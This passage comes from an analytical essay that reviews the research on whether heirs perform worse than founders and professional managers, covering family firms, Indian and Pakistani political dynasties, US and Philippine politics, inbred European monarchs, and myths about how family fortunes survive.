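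The size of this effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.8 standard deviations, and only about 75 of the departing CEOs had no son. The family data also look odd, because about 73% of the CEOs' first children were boys, when chance would produce about 51%. The researchers often had to ask people at the firm about a former boss's family, and a son who joined the business is easier to remember than a daughter who didn't. If firms that passed to sons reported their sons more fully, the instrument is not as random as it needs to be.

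Why an heir would neglect practices that raise profits is also puzzling. Lack of skill doesn't seem to fully explain it, because the gap hardly changed when Scur and Lemos controlled for education and managers' own opinions of how well run their firms were. However, these are rough measures of a CEO's ability.

They propose that family firms make an unspoken promise of secure jobs, often in return for lower pay, as earlier research on French family firms also suggests. A system that identifies slacking workers is worth installing only if the boss will discipline or dismiss them. An heir who did so would break the promise and damage the family's reputation, so heirs have less reason to install such a system than professional CEOs, who have no such promise to keep.

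One way to test the idea is to compare family firms that bear the family's name with those that don't, since a family has more reputation to lose when its name is on the company. Heir-run firms with the family's name had management scores 0.15 standard deviations below those of private non-family firms, and those without it scored 0.06 below. In Brazil, family firms without the family's name dismissed more workers during the 2009 recession, while those with it did not significantly change their rate of firing. These patterns fit the theory, but the difference in management scores between the two groups of heir-run firms falls just short of statistical significance. The patterns are also only correlations, and families that name companies after themselves may be more traditional in other ways too.

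Unspoken promises may help explain why heirs lag behind professionals, but not why they would lag behind founders. Founders' firms scored 0.33 standard deviations below firms with dispersed shareholders, slightly lower than heirs' firms, which scored 0.27 below. Among firms observed both before and after the founder left, management improved under both heirs and professionals, but more than twice as much under professionals. As in Denmark, part of the gap between heirs and professionals seems to come from improvements made by professionals rather than damage done by heirs.

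### Weighing the explanations

Of these explanations, poor selection has the most support. In Japan, heirs chosen by the family for their talent did better than heirs by birth, and in America heirs from selective colleges did about as well as professional managers. The Norwegian results also fit if abler children tend to find work elsewhere. This evidence doesn't cleanly separate ability from drive, since a family that looks for talent will usually look for ambition too. But it suggests that heirs do worse more because they get the job without serious competition than because they are related to the owner.

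The evidence on motivation is more direct, because Bandiera and colleagues measured how CEOs spent their time, but hours worked explain only a modest part of the gap between heirs and professional CEOs. Lost knowledge is a poor explanation for that gap, though it is a good one for the collapse of a startup whose founder dies. Promises to employees are a plausible explanation, but they have the least evidence.

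It would be wrong to add the shares explained in different studies, such as 18% in one and half in another, because they are shares of different gaps. The 18% that Bandiera and colleagues attribute to hours is a share of the gap between the groups of CEOs in their sample. The Norwegian gap is between other people running other firms, and the management scores measure something else.

Even within one sample, the shares could overlap. Suppose heirs trail professionals by 10 points, and the gap falls to 8 among CEOs who work the same hours and to 5 among firms with the same management practices. If the practices are poor because the heirs work fewer hours, allowing for both would still leave a gap of 5. Hours and practices together would then explain 5 points, not the 7 we get by adding their separate shares.

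The Norwegian finding that inside heirs account for the whole gap shows which heirs fall behind, but not why. They might be less able, work shorter hours, copy their parents or protect old employees. The loss under inside heirs could therefore include all of the loss from short hours.

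## Elected dynasties and hereditary monarchs

A family that owns a company can appoint any relative it likes, but a political family needs votes. Elections should therefore protect a constituency from a weak heir, while a family-controlled board may not protect a firm from one. The best evidence on whether elections do this comes from India, where George estimated the effects of founders and heirs separately.

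Politics runs in families more than most occupations do. George used census records from 30 democracies to calculate how much more likely people are to enter an occupation if their father was in it. On average they are five times as likely, but the figure is 53 times for medicine and 110 times for politics.

Indian MPs have considerable influence over local development. Each directs about $1 million a year of spending in the constituency, mostly on public works, and is supposed to chair a quarterly meeting with local officials to check on projects. George traced family ties using the official biographies of all 4,807 MPs since 1952 and affidavits from more than 105,000 candidates since 2003, which name each candidate's father or spouse. About 35% of villages had been represented by a member of a dynasty at some point, for an average of 16 years.

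### A model of inherited votes

In George's model, politicians pass on both ability and political capital to their children. Ability regresses to the mean, much as in the earlier examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, a parent of ability q has a child of expected ability ½ + ρ(q − ½), where ρ is between 0 and 1.

Political capital is a block of loyal votes that an incumbent builds up simply by being in office. If a share k of the electorate is loyal to her, she needs a share s of the remaining voters such that

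k + (1 − k)s > ½.

If 10% of voters are loyal to a politician, she wins with just over 44% of the rest. If she passes half of those loyal voters on to her daughter, the daughter needs about 47% of the other voters at her first election. After the daughter's first term, another 10% of voters have become loyal to her, bringing the total to 15%, so she needs only 41% of the others.

Running for office is costly, so people stand only if they have a reasonable chance of winning and doing the job well. The daughter's inherited votes make standing worthwhile for her even if she is less able than the typical candidate.

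Inherited votes can also weaken an heir's reasons to work. Voters can't see ability directly, so they judge an incumbent by whether she delivered something useful, such as a clinic. But if an heir would probably win anyway, the votes she gains by delivering the clinic rarely change the result. In a nearly hopeless seat, inherited votes can instead strengthen her reasons to work, because they may bring her close enough to winning for her effort to affect the result. Under the model, heirs may therefore work less, but not necessarily.

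Founders who want their children to succeed them have an extra reason to govern well. In the model, a politician in her last term would make no effort if she cared only about her own career. But if she wants her son to follow her, a good record helps him, because voters know that ability is partly inherited. This prediction assumes that politicians can win support only by governing well. George accepts that if they could also win it with private favours, a founder might use those to help her son instead.

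### Three designs

George estimated the effect of heirs from the close elections described earlier, the effect of founders from changes to constituency boundaries, and the effect of dynastic rule as a whole from the sex of MPs' children. Each estimate measures the effect on a village's wealth rank, which is its percentile on an index of household income, housing and possessions. The table gives the change in that rank in percentage points.

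| What is measured | Source of chance variation | One extra year | One standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs | Close elections | −2.6 | −12 |
| Founders | Redrawn boundaries | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Dynastic rule overall | Sex of MPs' children | −1.6 | −7 |

A standard deviation in time under either an heir or a founder is about five years, or one parliamentary term. In *Good Fathers & Lemon Sons*, a World Bank blog post, George explains that one term under an heir would move a village from the middle of its district's wealth ranking down to the 38th percentile.

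The overall figure is less clear. The draft gives 7 points in its introduction and conclusion, but its detailed results imply about 12, since they show a standard deviation of 7.8 years and a drop of 1.6 points for each year.

### Heirs who narrowly won

The close elections also show heirs doing worse on other measures. A village's rank for public goods fell by about one point for each year under an heir, with worse provision of schools, health care and sanitation. In a survey by the Association for Democratic Reforms, voters rated heirs about 15 percentiles lower than other politicians, and the gap was widest for effort.

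The size of the effect on wealth is hard to believe. Each year under an heir reduced the share of households living in a brick house by 3.9 percentage points, or almost 20 points over a five-year term. An Indian parliamentary constituency has around two million people, so an MP's development fund comes to about 50 cents per person a year. Heirs would have to affect much larger government programmes, or the private economy, to do that much damage.

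George also tested heirs using the 2008 boundary changes, which moved some villages that had never had the founder as their MP into an heir's constituency. Their wealth rank fell by only 0.3 points for each year under the heir relative to villages that stayed in the old constituency, and the difference was not statistically significant. He attributes the weak result to timing, because the new boundaries first applied at the 2009 election and he measured wealth in 2011 and 2012. This is reasonable, since few people rebuild their house within three years. But the close elections go back only to 2003, so they allowed little more time for such changes.

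### Are heirs in close races unusually weak?

An heir who barely wins despite a famous name may be weaker than most, so the close elections may exaggerate the harm. George tested this using swings in the popularity of whole parties. Suppose an heir wins by two points in a year when her party's other candidates in the state gained five points and her rival's party lost three. Without those swings, she would have lost by six. Another heir might also win by two points, but in a terrible year for her party, when she would normally have won by ten. The second heir is probably the better politician, although both appear in the data as narrow winners. George estimated the effect separately for these two types of heir.

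| Heirs in close races | Change in village wealth rank per year |
|---|---|
| All | −2.5 |
| Would have lost without party swings | −4.0 |
| Would have won without party swings | −1.7 |
| Would have won by the median heir's margin, about 9.5 points | −0.5 |

The worry is therefore justified. The typical heir does about three points of harm over a term, compared with 12 for heirs in close races as a whole. The smaller figure is a better guide to what Indian voters can expect from an heir, and it is much easier to reconcile with an MP's modest budget.

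The method assumes that a party's swing has no effect of its own on a village's development. This assumption could fail if a popular party wins power and directs money to its own MPs, though George found no relationship between swings and economic outcomes. The figure for the typical heir comes from only 3,558 villages. Villages in the same constituency share a politician, so there are far fewer heirs than villages, and I would not put much weight on the exact size of the estimate.

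### Founders and their sons

A founder's effect is hard to separate from an heir's because most heirs run in the parent's old seat, so both represent the same villages. Redrawn constituency boundaries make it possible to separate the two. For example, Prem Kumar Dhumal represented Hamirpur, in the north Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, and his son Anurag Thakur later took over the seat. By then, some villages that Dhumal had represented were in the neighbouring constituency, so Thakur never represented them.

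George compared villages like these with others in their new constituency that had never had an MP from a dynasty. Each year under a founder raised a village's wealth rank by about 0.3 points and its public goods rank by about half a point. Moving to a new constituency had no effect by itself, so the boundary change doesn't explain the gains.

The evidence may still reveal little about what founders do differently, because a politician counts as a founder only if a relative later wins a seat. An able MP, or one who happened to be in office during good harvests, will find it easier to launch a son's career. Political founders would then look good for much the same reason as founders of successful companies, which is that people identify both after things have gone well.

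Researchers can avoid this problem by using the sex of a politician's children, which is known before anyone can tell whether a dynasty will follow. Women make up only 9% of candidates in India, so a politician with a son has a better chance of passing on the seat than one with only daughters. Among politicians with the same number of children, having a son roughly doubled the chance of founding a dynasty, from about 1.5% to just over 3%.

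MPs with sons also did more in office. They were about two percentage points more likely to complete a local project (the usual rate is 83%) and six points more likely to hold the quarterly meeting with officials (the usual rate is 39%). Voters rated them slightly higher. They were no more likely to buy votes, which suggests that they were not just building a private following for their sons.

These differences are small, but they are good evidence that the hope of a dynasty makes some politicians work harder. The main doubt is whether parents of sons differ in other ways. Some families keep having children until they get a boy, and parents have been able to choose a child's sex since the technology reached India in the 1980s. George got similar results when he used only the sex of the first child, but that doesn't rule out sex selection among younger politicians.

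### Better at first, then worse

Places whose MPs had sons should benefit while the parent is in office and suffer once the son takes over. George found this pattern, which he calls a reversal of fortune. These places developed faster in the early decades after independence but had much worse results between 1989 and 2009, when most heirs entered parliament, and they ended the period poorer than others.

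A general preference for sons, or a difference in the politics of men with daughters, would not easily explain why the effect changes direction. The pattern was also absent in strongholds of the Communist parties, which disapprove of dynasties. This is some of the study's best evidence, because another explanation would have to account for both the timing and the absence in Communist strongholds.

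The size of the overall loss is much less certain. Few MPs found dynasties, so an extra year under an MP with a son adds only 0.06 years of dynastic rule to a village's history. To estimate the effect of a full year of dynastic rule, the method divides the difference for each year under an MP with a son by 0.06. This turns a difference of about 0.1 points into an estimate of 1.6 points, and makes any error about 17 times larger. The same problem arose with first-born sons in Denmark, but the multiplication is even greater here.

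A flaw in the method could make the effect of dynastic rule look better than it is. An MP who hopes that his son will succeed him may work harder, and the village benefits even if the son never wins a seat and no dynasty forms.

The separate results for founders and heirs provide a rough check on the overall estimate of a loss of 1.6 points a year. In villages that had a dynasty, founders served for an average of 7.4 years and heirs for 8.4. If founders add 0.3 points a year and heirs subtract 2.6, the average loss is about 1.2 points a year, close to the overall estimate. But if heirs subtract only 0.5, as the typical heir seems to, the average loss is about 0.1 points. The overall estimate therefore fits the separate results only if most heirs are as bad as those in close races. It seems more likely that the true overall effect is negative but much smaller than either 7 or 12 points.

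The drop from founder to heir is easier to estimate. Adding the founder's gain of 0.3 to the typical heir's loss of 0.5 gives a difference of 0.8 points a year, or four points over a term. Most studies of firms have no comparable figure because they measure only the gap between heirs and professional CEOs. This estimate is also rough, because many of the founders left office decades before anyone measured the villages' wealth, so their effects had much longer to fade or build up.

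### Why Indian heirs do worse

Heirs inherit votes from their parents. The correlation between a parent's vote share and an heir's is 0.24, compared with 0.58 between the same politician's vote shares at different elections in the same seat. Politicians from outside the dynasties win many more votes at the next election if their constituents think they have done well. This relationship is very weak for heirs, so they have less to gain from doing well.

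Boundary changes allow a test of whether inherited votes cause heirs to work less. After 2008, many heirs kept part of the parent's old constituency and gained areas where the family had no history. George compared the same heir's record at different levels of overlap with the parent's old constituency. When the overlap was 10 percentage points greater, the heir won about 1.2 points more of the vote, and projects were 0.14 points less likely to be completed.

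The median heir's seat has a 60% overlap with the parent's, which implies a fall in project completion of 0.84 points. That is 35% of the overall 2.4-point gap between heirs and other politicians, and George rounds this share to about 40%. In his summaries, he also gives a fall of 2.8 points for each 10-point increase in overlap, but that is 20 times the figure in his results and would imply that inherited votes explain far more than the entire gap.

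The comparison holds the heir's ability fixed, so it is more direct evidence on motivation than most of the studies of firms. But an heir's overlap usually came in the later term, so an MP who completed more projects in her second term because she had learned the job would produce the same pattern. Later projects also had less time to be completed, which would have the opposite effect. The 40% is a share of the gap in completed projects, not of the gap in village wealth.

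The rest of the gap may come partly from poor selection. Sons-in-law were 4.4 percentage points more likely than sons to complete a project. Since heirs overall trail other politicians by only 2.4 points, sons-in-law may do better than politicians with no family ties. In the Japanese results, sons-in-law also ran companies better than sons did. Political families can choose a son-in-law for his ability, which they can't do with a son they already have. Each additional brother also raised an heir's completion rate by 0.4 points, as one would expect if families with more sons can choose a better one.

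But neither comparison isolates ability. A son-in-law usually has a different surname and may inherit fewer loyal voters, so he may need to work harder to keep the seat. The difference between sons and sons-in-law could therefore result from weak incentives, like the rest of the gap.

### Other evidence from close elections

*Inherent Quality or Nepotism?* (Tantri and Thota, 2014) also studied close Indian races, comparing heirs who narrowly beat politicians from outside the dynasties with outsiders who narrowly beat heirs. Heirs did worse on economic growth, crime, their use of development funds and their work in parliament, and no better on any other measure. This makes it less likely that George's results depend on his choice of household possessions as a measure. But because the study also relies on close races, it has the same bias towards weak heirs.

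The Pakistani evidence concerns families that have held power for much longer. Malik, Mirza and Platteau (2021), in *Entrenched Political Dynasties and Development Under Competitive Clientelism*, traced political families in Punjab, the country's largest province, over 19 elections between 1921 and 2013. They classed a family as an entrenched dynasty if it had won a seat in at least 11 of those elections. Only 32 of 718 families qualified, and they won about a tenth of the seats between 2002 and 2013. One entrenched family, the Legharis, has held more than 80 seats over the century.

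Economists used satellite images of lights at night to measure economic growth. Lights grew about 16 percentage points less in areas where a member of an entrenched dynasty had narrowly won than in areas where one had narrowly lost. Households in the areas where the dynasty had won also owned fewer goods such as refrigerators and washing machines, although there was no clear difference in roads.

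The estimate for night lights is very large. Across all areas, regardless of the winning margin, the difference in growth was only about three points. In India, George found that heirs who won close races reduced the growth of lights by 0.44 points a year, or about two points over a term. Old landowning families in Punjab may well do more damage than the average Indian heir, but the study's dates also conflict. Malik and colleagues describe the outcome as growth during the winner's term, yet their satellite data are described as covering 2014 to 2019, after the terms that began in 2002 and 2008 had ended.

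### Narrow and comfortable wins in Pakistan

The harm dynasts do to development in Punjab appears mainly after narrow wins. Malik and colleagues estimated a loss of 16 points in the closest races, 13 when they included margins of up to 20 points, and 5 when they included margins of up to 50. They conclude that dynasts who win comfortably don't hold back development.

This result is surprising if heirs do badly because they feel safe, since the safest should then work least and do the most harm. Malik and colleagues instead explain it with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which powerful groups sometimes block progress because it would help their rivals. A politician facing strong competition would risk losing office by doing this, and one with a monopoly of power has no need to. Those in between, who have power but could lose it, have the most reason to keep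 their voters poor and dependent.

Politics in rural Punjab provides some support for this. Landowners can offer their tenants loans, protection from the police and help in court in return for votes. The economists cite fieldwork describing landlords who opposed secular schooling for fear of losing cheap labour, and school buildings used as cowsheds. In constituencies dominated by entrenched dynasties, voters were more likely to say that tribal leaders or the need for protection influenced their choice, and less likely to mention development projects.

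This evidence does not show that a close race makes a dynasty block development. A simpler explanation is that entrenched dynasts in close races are weak politicians, as in India, where the harm was also much smaller among heirs who would normally have won comfortably. If more popular heirs are also more able, their ability could more than make up for their weaker incentives. Malik and colleagues also accept that their results for wider margins are only correlations, since places that a dynasty wins easily differ in many ways from places where it struggles.

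The study's results also depend on how long a family has been in power. Lowering the threshold from 11 terms to seven made the estimates inconsistent, and with lower thresholds dynasties seemed to help development. The study is therefore better read as evidence about a small group of very old families than about heirs in general. Its results look a little like the Indian pattern of good founders and bad heirs, but a family with five terms will usually have had heirs in office already.

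In a later version with the same title, Mirza, Malik and Platteau (2025) change the comparison and report that families whose influence goes back to colonial times have a worse effect on development than other families. In the 2021 version, a politician's family background by itself did not predict the growth of lights. It is therefore still unclear whether the damage comes from long tenure or from the kind of family that tends to have it.

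### Inbreeding and the ability of kings

Politicians have to win elections, so an heir's ability affects whether she gets the job. Hereditary monarchs usually take the throne under rules of succession, regardless of ability, which makes it easier to study whether a weak leader does any harm.

In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) rated European monarchs' cognitive ability and compared it with how well their states did. The working paper covered the reigns of 331 monarchs in 13 states between 990 and 1800, according to the NBER summary *Do Leaders Matter?* The published version covers 399, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026).

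States did better under abler rulers, but historians may have judged kings able because their reigns went well or because they inherited rich, peaceful countries. The economists therefore used inbreeding as an instrumental variable for ability. Royal families often married relatives, which lowered the ability of some of their children, and kingdoms did not choose heirs based on how closely their parents were related.

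Geneticists measure inbreeding by the chance that a person inherits two copies of the same ancestral gene, one from each parent. For the child of first cousins, the chance is 1 in 16, or about 6%, if there were no earlier marriages between relatives. Royal families usually had such marriages. Charles II of Spain was the son of an uncle and his niece, which would normally give a figure of 12.5%, but generations of marriages among the Habsburgs had raised it to about 25%. Ottinger and Voigtländer included the effect of these earlier marriages, which a ruler's parents could hardly have calculated.

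Rulers who were more inbred were less able, and their states did worse. The economists describe the effect of a ruler's ability as sizeable, on a state's general performance and on whether it gained or lost territory. The result for territory is especially useful because changes in borders don't depend on historians' opinions of the ruler.

But inbreeding can harm a state in ways other than lowering its ruler's ability. Charles II had no children, and his death in 1700 started a war over the succession, in which Spain lost most of its other European territories. Much of that loss came from his infertility rather than how he governed. Dynasties also married relatives to keep land in the family, so the marriages themselves could affect borders. If problems like these were common, the method would attribute some of the harm they caused to low ability.

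### What parliaments changed

A ruler's ability made no difference to the state's performance where a parliament limited the monarch's power. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2020) suggested in the working paper that these limits protected northern Europe from less able rulers, because parliaments were growing stronger there even though royal families were especially likely to marry relatives.

A constraint of this kind limits both the good and the harm a hereditary ruler can do. Suppose that, without a parliament, an able king raises a country's income by 10% and a poor one lowers it by 10%. If a parliament makes the main decisions, neither king changes income much. The country loses the benefit of an able king, but the protection from a poor one is valuable because a hereditary system can't choose between candidates, and children vary widely in ability even when their parents are exceptional.

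Because parliaments did not arise at random, the countries that had them may also have had richer merchants or better officials, either of which could have kept the state running under a weak king. The difference between constrained and unconstrained monarchs is therefore weaker evidence of causation than the inbreeding result.

The study of monarchs compares hereditary rulers with one another, so it tests whether a ruler's ability matters, not whether heirs are worse than founders or leaders chosen in some other way. It supports only one step in the selection explanation, that less able leaders do worse. The other step, that heirs are on average less able than these other leaders, needs separate evidence.

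A parliament can constrain a national leader's decisions, but this doesn't make weak heirs among its own members work harder for their constituencies. An Indian MP is one of more than 500 and has little influence on national policy, but he can still fail to finish a water project or to meet local officials.

### The case for hereditary rule

Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, argue that heredity can improve government when little else restrains a ruler. A dictator who expects his daughter to succeed him has a reason to look after the country she will govern, while one who expects to lose power in ten years has reason to take what he can. Suppose a harbour costs 100 and brings the ruler 8 a year. It would return only 80 during ten years in power, but 240 if his family ruled for 30, which would make it worth building.

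"The Logic of Hereditary Rule", a study of national leaders between 1874 and 2004, found that economies grew faster under hereditary leaders, but only where constraints on the leader were weak. This seems to conflict with the study of monarchs, in which low ability did the most damage when the ruler was unconstrained. Both findings can be right because the monarch study compares able rulers with less able ones, while the other compares hereditary leaders with those who came to power by other means. In an unconstrained state, an able king is better than an incompetent one, but even an average king may be better than a general who has just seized power and expects to be overthrown himself.

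The results may be biased in favour of hereditary leaders. Besley and Reynal-Querol also found that hereditary rule was more likely to end when growth was poor. They interpret this as part of the bargain, since a family that governs badly risks losing the throne. But it also means that the dynasties that lasted were disproportionately those with good growth, whether or not they caused it. A family that ruled during an oil boom will probably supply more of the hereditary leaders in the data than one that ruled during a famine.

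The Indian results support the idea about horizons in a very different setting. MPs with sons worked harder, even though they faced elections and had little chance of founding a dynasty. This seems to be true of heirs as well as newcomers, since voters rated heirs with sons higher than heirs with only daughters. An heir can therefore have the same reason as a founder to plan ahead. In India, though, heirs also inherit votes, and on average these seem to matter more than the reason to plan ahead.

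## Whether wealth and power shrink as families pass them on

Heirs can keep their positions even when they perform badly. In Punjab, the entrenched dynasties that Malik and colleagues linked to slower development kept winning seats for decades. In India, inherited votes help weak heirs stay in office. An heir who holds most of the votes in a company is even more secure, because the other shareholders can't dismiss him.

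A weak heir may not make his family poorer. Suppose he takes over a firm worth $10 million that earns 7% a year under him and would have earned 10% under a professional. If he reinvests all the profit for 30 years, the firm will be worth about $76 million. That is well below the $174 million it would have reached under the professional, but more than seven times its starting value. To find out whether families lose power at each hand-off, researchers have to track their offices and fortunes directly.

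### How office passes to relatives

A politician's daughter may win a seat because talent runs in the family, or because her mother's time in office gave her a known name and useful contacts. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder (2009), in *Political Dynasties*, tried to separate these explanations using the family ties of everyone who served in the US Congress between 1789 and 1996.

In their model, a politician has political capital k, which covers anything that helps her win, including ability. She gains an amount of power y, and her successor starts with political capital of

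δk + γy.

The first term is what she would pass on even if she never held office, and the second is what holding office adds. Long-serving politicians could have more relatives in Congress even if γ were zero, because a high k would help both them and their children. So simply comparing long and short careers can't show that power itself passes down.

The economists instead compared House members who narrowly won their first re-election with those who narrowly lost. They excluded members who already had relatives in Congress, so the result can't be explained by established dynasties being better at winning close races. Among members whose races were decided by less than 2.5 points, 8.2% of winners and 3.6% of losers later had a relative in Congress. Those percentages represent about 22 winners and nine losers, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

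Some of the losers won a seat again later, so the comparison understates the effect of a longer career. After correcting for this and including races that were less close, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that serving more than one term raised the chance of a relative later holding office by about six percentage points, roughly doubling it. They got a similar but less precise result when they used the re-election rate of a member's party colleagues in the same state and year as an instrumental variable. Each further term seemed to add less than the one before.

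But more than 90% of the narrow winners had no later relative in Congress. Members who came from a dynasty were only 7.6 percentage points more likely than others to have a relative follow them, which implies that roughly 15% of them did. Most American dynasties therefore end quickly. The Breckinridge family, which sent 17 members to Congress between 1789 and 1978, is a rare exception. Heirs who reached Congress also did not have longer careers than other members.

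Winning office appears to have a larger effect in the Philippines. Querubin (2016), in *Family and Politics*, found that candidates who narrowly won their first election were about five times as likely to have a relative in office later as those who narrowly lost and never served. His earlier estimate was four times. He excluded losers who won office later, which may have removed the most determined politicians from the comparison group and inflated the ratio. He also compared some time in office with none, whereas the American study compared longer careers with shorter ones.

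Querubin argues that Philippine incumbents use public resources to help their relatives' campaigns. Term limits may do little to stop this, because relatives can take turns in office. PCIJ's *7 reasons why the party list system serves dynasties not democracy* (2026) describes how Robert Estrella gave up his party-list seat to his brother in 2013 and returned to Congress in 2022.

Holding office helps relatives win office later in some countries but not in others. In Argentina, five more years in Congress raised a legislator's chance of later having a relative in Congress by eight percentage points, according to VoxEU. But Van Coppenolle and Smith (2022), in *Dynasties in Historical Political Economy*, report that similar studies found no effect in Norway or the United Kingdom. They attribute the long decline of dynasties in most rich democracies to parties taking over recruitment and campaigning.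 A famous surname helps a candidate less when parties select the candidates and voters mainly choose between parties.

### Dynasties that replace one another

The number of dynastic politicians can stay the same while individual families lose power. Before the 2025 elections in the Philippines, members of political families held 216 of 253 district seats in the lower house, according to GMA News' *Over 250 district, party-list reps belong to political dynasties*. Afterwards they held 212 of 254. They held 71 of the 82 governorships both before and after. But CoverStory's *12 dynasties lose gubernatorial races* (2025) reports that only about 58 ruling clans kept their province, and that eight of the new governors had beaten members of rival clans.

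That means nearly a fifth of the ruling clans lost their province in a single election. If the same proportion lost every three years and none came back, half would have lost their provinces in about ten years, even if every governor still came from some dynasty. But a defeated clan often has relatives in other offices, so it may well come back.

In India, the share of legislators from political families varies widely by party. The Association for Democratic Reforms found dynastic backgrounds among 32% of the Congress party's legislators, 17% of those in the ruling BJP and 8% of those in the Communist Party of India (Marxist). Strong party organisation may explain some of the difference. Congress also governed for decades before the BJP first led a government, so more of its politicians have had a chance to pass a seat to their children.

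### Where the 30% figure comes from

Consultants often tell business owners that only 30% of family firms reach the second generation, 13% the third and 3% the fourth. The figures go back to a 1987 study by the management scholar John Ward. According to Family Business Magazine's *A critical look at ‘survival’ statistics*, his team looked up 200 Illinois manufacturers in annual directories from 1924 to 1984. In 1984, 20% were still independent firms with the same name, and 13% still belonged to the same family.

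Unlike the consultants, Ward (2011) says in *The Challenge of Keeping a Family Firm Alive* that 13% of successful family businesses last *through* the third generation. If a generation is 30 years, lasting through the third takes 90 years, while reaching it takes only 60. The misquotation is so common that a blurb for Ward's *Keeping the Family Business Healthy* says firms survive "until" the second generation.

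The 30% may also be a share of only the firms that disappeared, rather than of the whole sample. In the magazine's account, 32% of the firms that disappeared had lasted at least 60 years. The surviving firms had also lasted that long, since they existed in both 1924 and 1984, and including them brings the share to about 46% of the whole sample. Other accounts apply the figure of about a third to all the firms, so the 46% is not a reliable replacement for the 30%.

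For new businesses, though, 30% is far too optimistic, because Ward's team started with firms operating in 1924, which had already survived the years when most failures happen. Ward cites another estimate that fewer than 5% of all businesses ever started pass to a next-generation successor.

The figures also don't show that family firms are unusually fragile, because the study had no comparison group. Banyan Global's *Do Most Family Businesses Really Fail By the Third Generation?* points out that listed companies last only about 15 years on average. This isn't a fair comparison, because the average includes companies that failed young, and a company can leave the stock market because someone bought it at a good price.

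### Why a sale is not a failure

Ward's study also counted firms that were sold as not surviving. If a family sold its foundry to a competitor for $40 million and bought warehouses with the money, the foundry would count the same as one that had gone bankrupt. Oregon State University's *Second look* at the statistic notes that mergers and other changes of ownership counted as failures too. The Family Business Consulting Group's *Family business survival* adds that even closing a firm can be a success if the industry is dying and the family winds the business down carefully.

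A study by Thomas Zellweger and colleagues shows how misleading this way of counting can be. The families in their sample controlled an average of 3.4 companies and had controlled 6.1 over their history. By the test in Ward's study, the average family had 2.7 failures, although it still controlled more than three companies. But because all these families were still in business, the study doesn't show how many others had lost everything.

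Selling the firm usually reduces the family's power, even when it makes the family richer. The owners of a town's largest employer can decide whom to hire and where to build. If they sell and put the money into an index fund, they give up that influence.

### Does the money disappear in three generations?

The wealth version of the claim about firms is that 70% of rich families lose their money by the second generation and 90% by the third. Grubman, in *A Renewed Call for Accurate Research about Family Wealth Longevity*, traced the 70% through its citations and concluded that it came mainly from Ward's study. Someone had subtracted 30% from 100% and applied the result to wealth, which Ward had not measured.

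Others credit the claim to the Williams Group, a consulting firm, but neither origin makes the 70% figure credible. *Why most family business and wealth transition plans fail*, from CPABC, an accountants' association in British Columbia, says this research defines failure as losing control of a business or fortune involuntarily, for example through bad investments or family feuds. This definition sensibly excludes sales the family wanted. But another article in Oregon State University's *Second look* series says the consultants gave few details of how they studied the families and didn't say whether they asked all of them the same questions. Accounts of the sample range from 2,500 families to more than 3,200.

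In 1986, the economists Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes made a milder version of the claim, arguing that almost all of a family's advantage in earnings disappears within three generations. A parent-child correlation well below one seems to imply this, but only if we multiply it by itself for each generation, which Stuhler warns against. Their claim is also about earnings, and a family can pass on money more directly than the ability to earn it.

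InvestmentNews' *What history says about the fleeting fortunes of America's wealthiest families* describes an American study that followed wealth from grandparents to grandchildren. Among grandchildren of men in the richest 0.1%, 13.5% reached the richest 1%. That is more than 13 times the rate in the population, but most of these grandchildren still fell short. Among grandchildren of people at the 98th percentile, 4% reached the richest 1%.

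### Florence, 1427 and 2011

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, looked for family advantages that had lasted almost six centuries. A 1427 tax survey in Florence recorded each household's surname, occupation and assets. The economists used it to estimate average earnings and wealth for each surname, then compared these estimates with the 2011 tax records of people in the city with the same surname.

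Surnames whose holders earned 10% more in 1427 had holders who earned about 0.4% more in 2011, an elasticity of about 0.04. People whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile in 1427 earned about 5% more than people whose surname ranked at the 10th, and had about 12% more property wealth. Surnames common among lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths in 1427 were also more common in the same occupation in the 2000s.

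About 20 generations separate the two dates, so any remaining advantage is surprising. If each generation had inherited half its parents' advantage, roughly the rate in Italy today, less than a millionth would be left. For 0.04 to remain, each generation would have had to inherit about 85%. Barone and Mocetti found evidence that children's positions depended much more on their parents' in the fifteenth century than they do now, which could explain some of the persistence.

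Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent, and the economists had to estimate people's 1427 earnings from their occupations. But the link became slightly stronger when they gave more weight to rare surnames, whose holders are more likely to share ancestors. A check in which they assigned surnames at random confirmed that real surnames carry information about status.

The study shows only that a small advantage can last for centuries. An elasticity of 0.04 and a gap of 5% in 2011 together imply that the higher-ranked families in 1427 earned three or four times as much as the lower-ranked ones, so almost all of that lead has gone. Banyan Global cites the study as a reason for business families not to worry that their wealth will evaporate, but the loss of such a large lead suggests nearly the opposite.

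### What divides a fortune

The simplest cause of decline is having several children. If a founder leaves a company equally to three children and each of them does the same, every grandchild owns a ninth. For each heir to be as rich as the founder, the fortune would have to triple every generation, which takes growth of 3.7% a year over 30 years, after inflation, tax and spending. With two children, it takes 2.3%, or 4.1% if there were a 40% inheritance tax. Marriage can offset the division. If two heirs each marry someone as rich as themselves, each couple has as much as the founder did.

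Dividing ownership among heirs also creates disagreements. A cousin who works at the company may want it to reinvest its profits, while one with a 3% stake and no job there may prefer dividends or a sale. Fortune (2026) notes that relatives tend to differ more about cashing out as a family grows. Regression in ability also matters, though less if the family is willing to hire a manager.

In politics, a large family can be an advantage. In *Politician Family Networks and Electoral Outcomes*, Cruz, Labonne and Querubin (2015) reconstructed marriage ties in more than 15,000 Philippine villages and found that the same candidate won a larger share of the vote in villages where their family was better connected. Dividing shares among more heirs leaves less for each, but a relative who becomes mayor can help the others win. Dulay and Go argue in *When running for office runs in the family* that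 relatives who hold several offices at once also displace rivals who might oppose them, and do not necessarily bring more development.

European monarchs with larger families were also less likely to lose the throne by force between 1000 and 1799, according to research cited by Van Coppenolle and Smith.

### What holds it together

Primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits everything, prevents the inheritance from being divided. In a monarchy, everyone also knows in advance who will rule. Van Coppenolle and Smith describe the argument that a young heir has time to wait for the throne, and that nobles have less reason to plot if they expect the dynasty to continue and reward them. The family preserves its power this way but gives up any choice of successor, which increases the risk of a weak heir.

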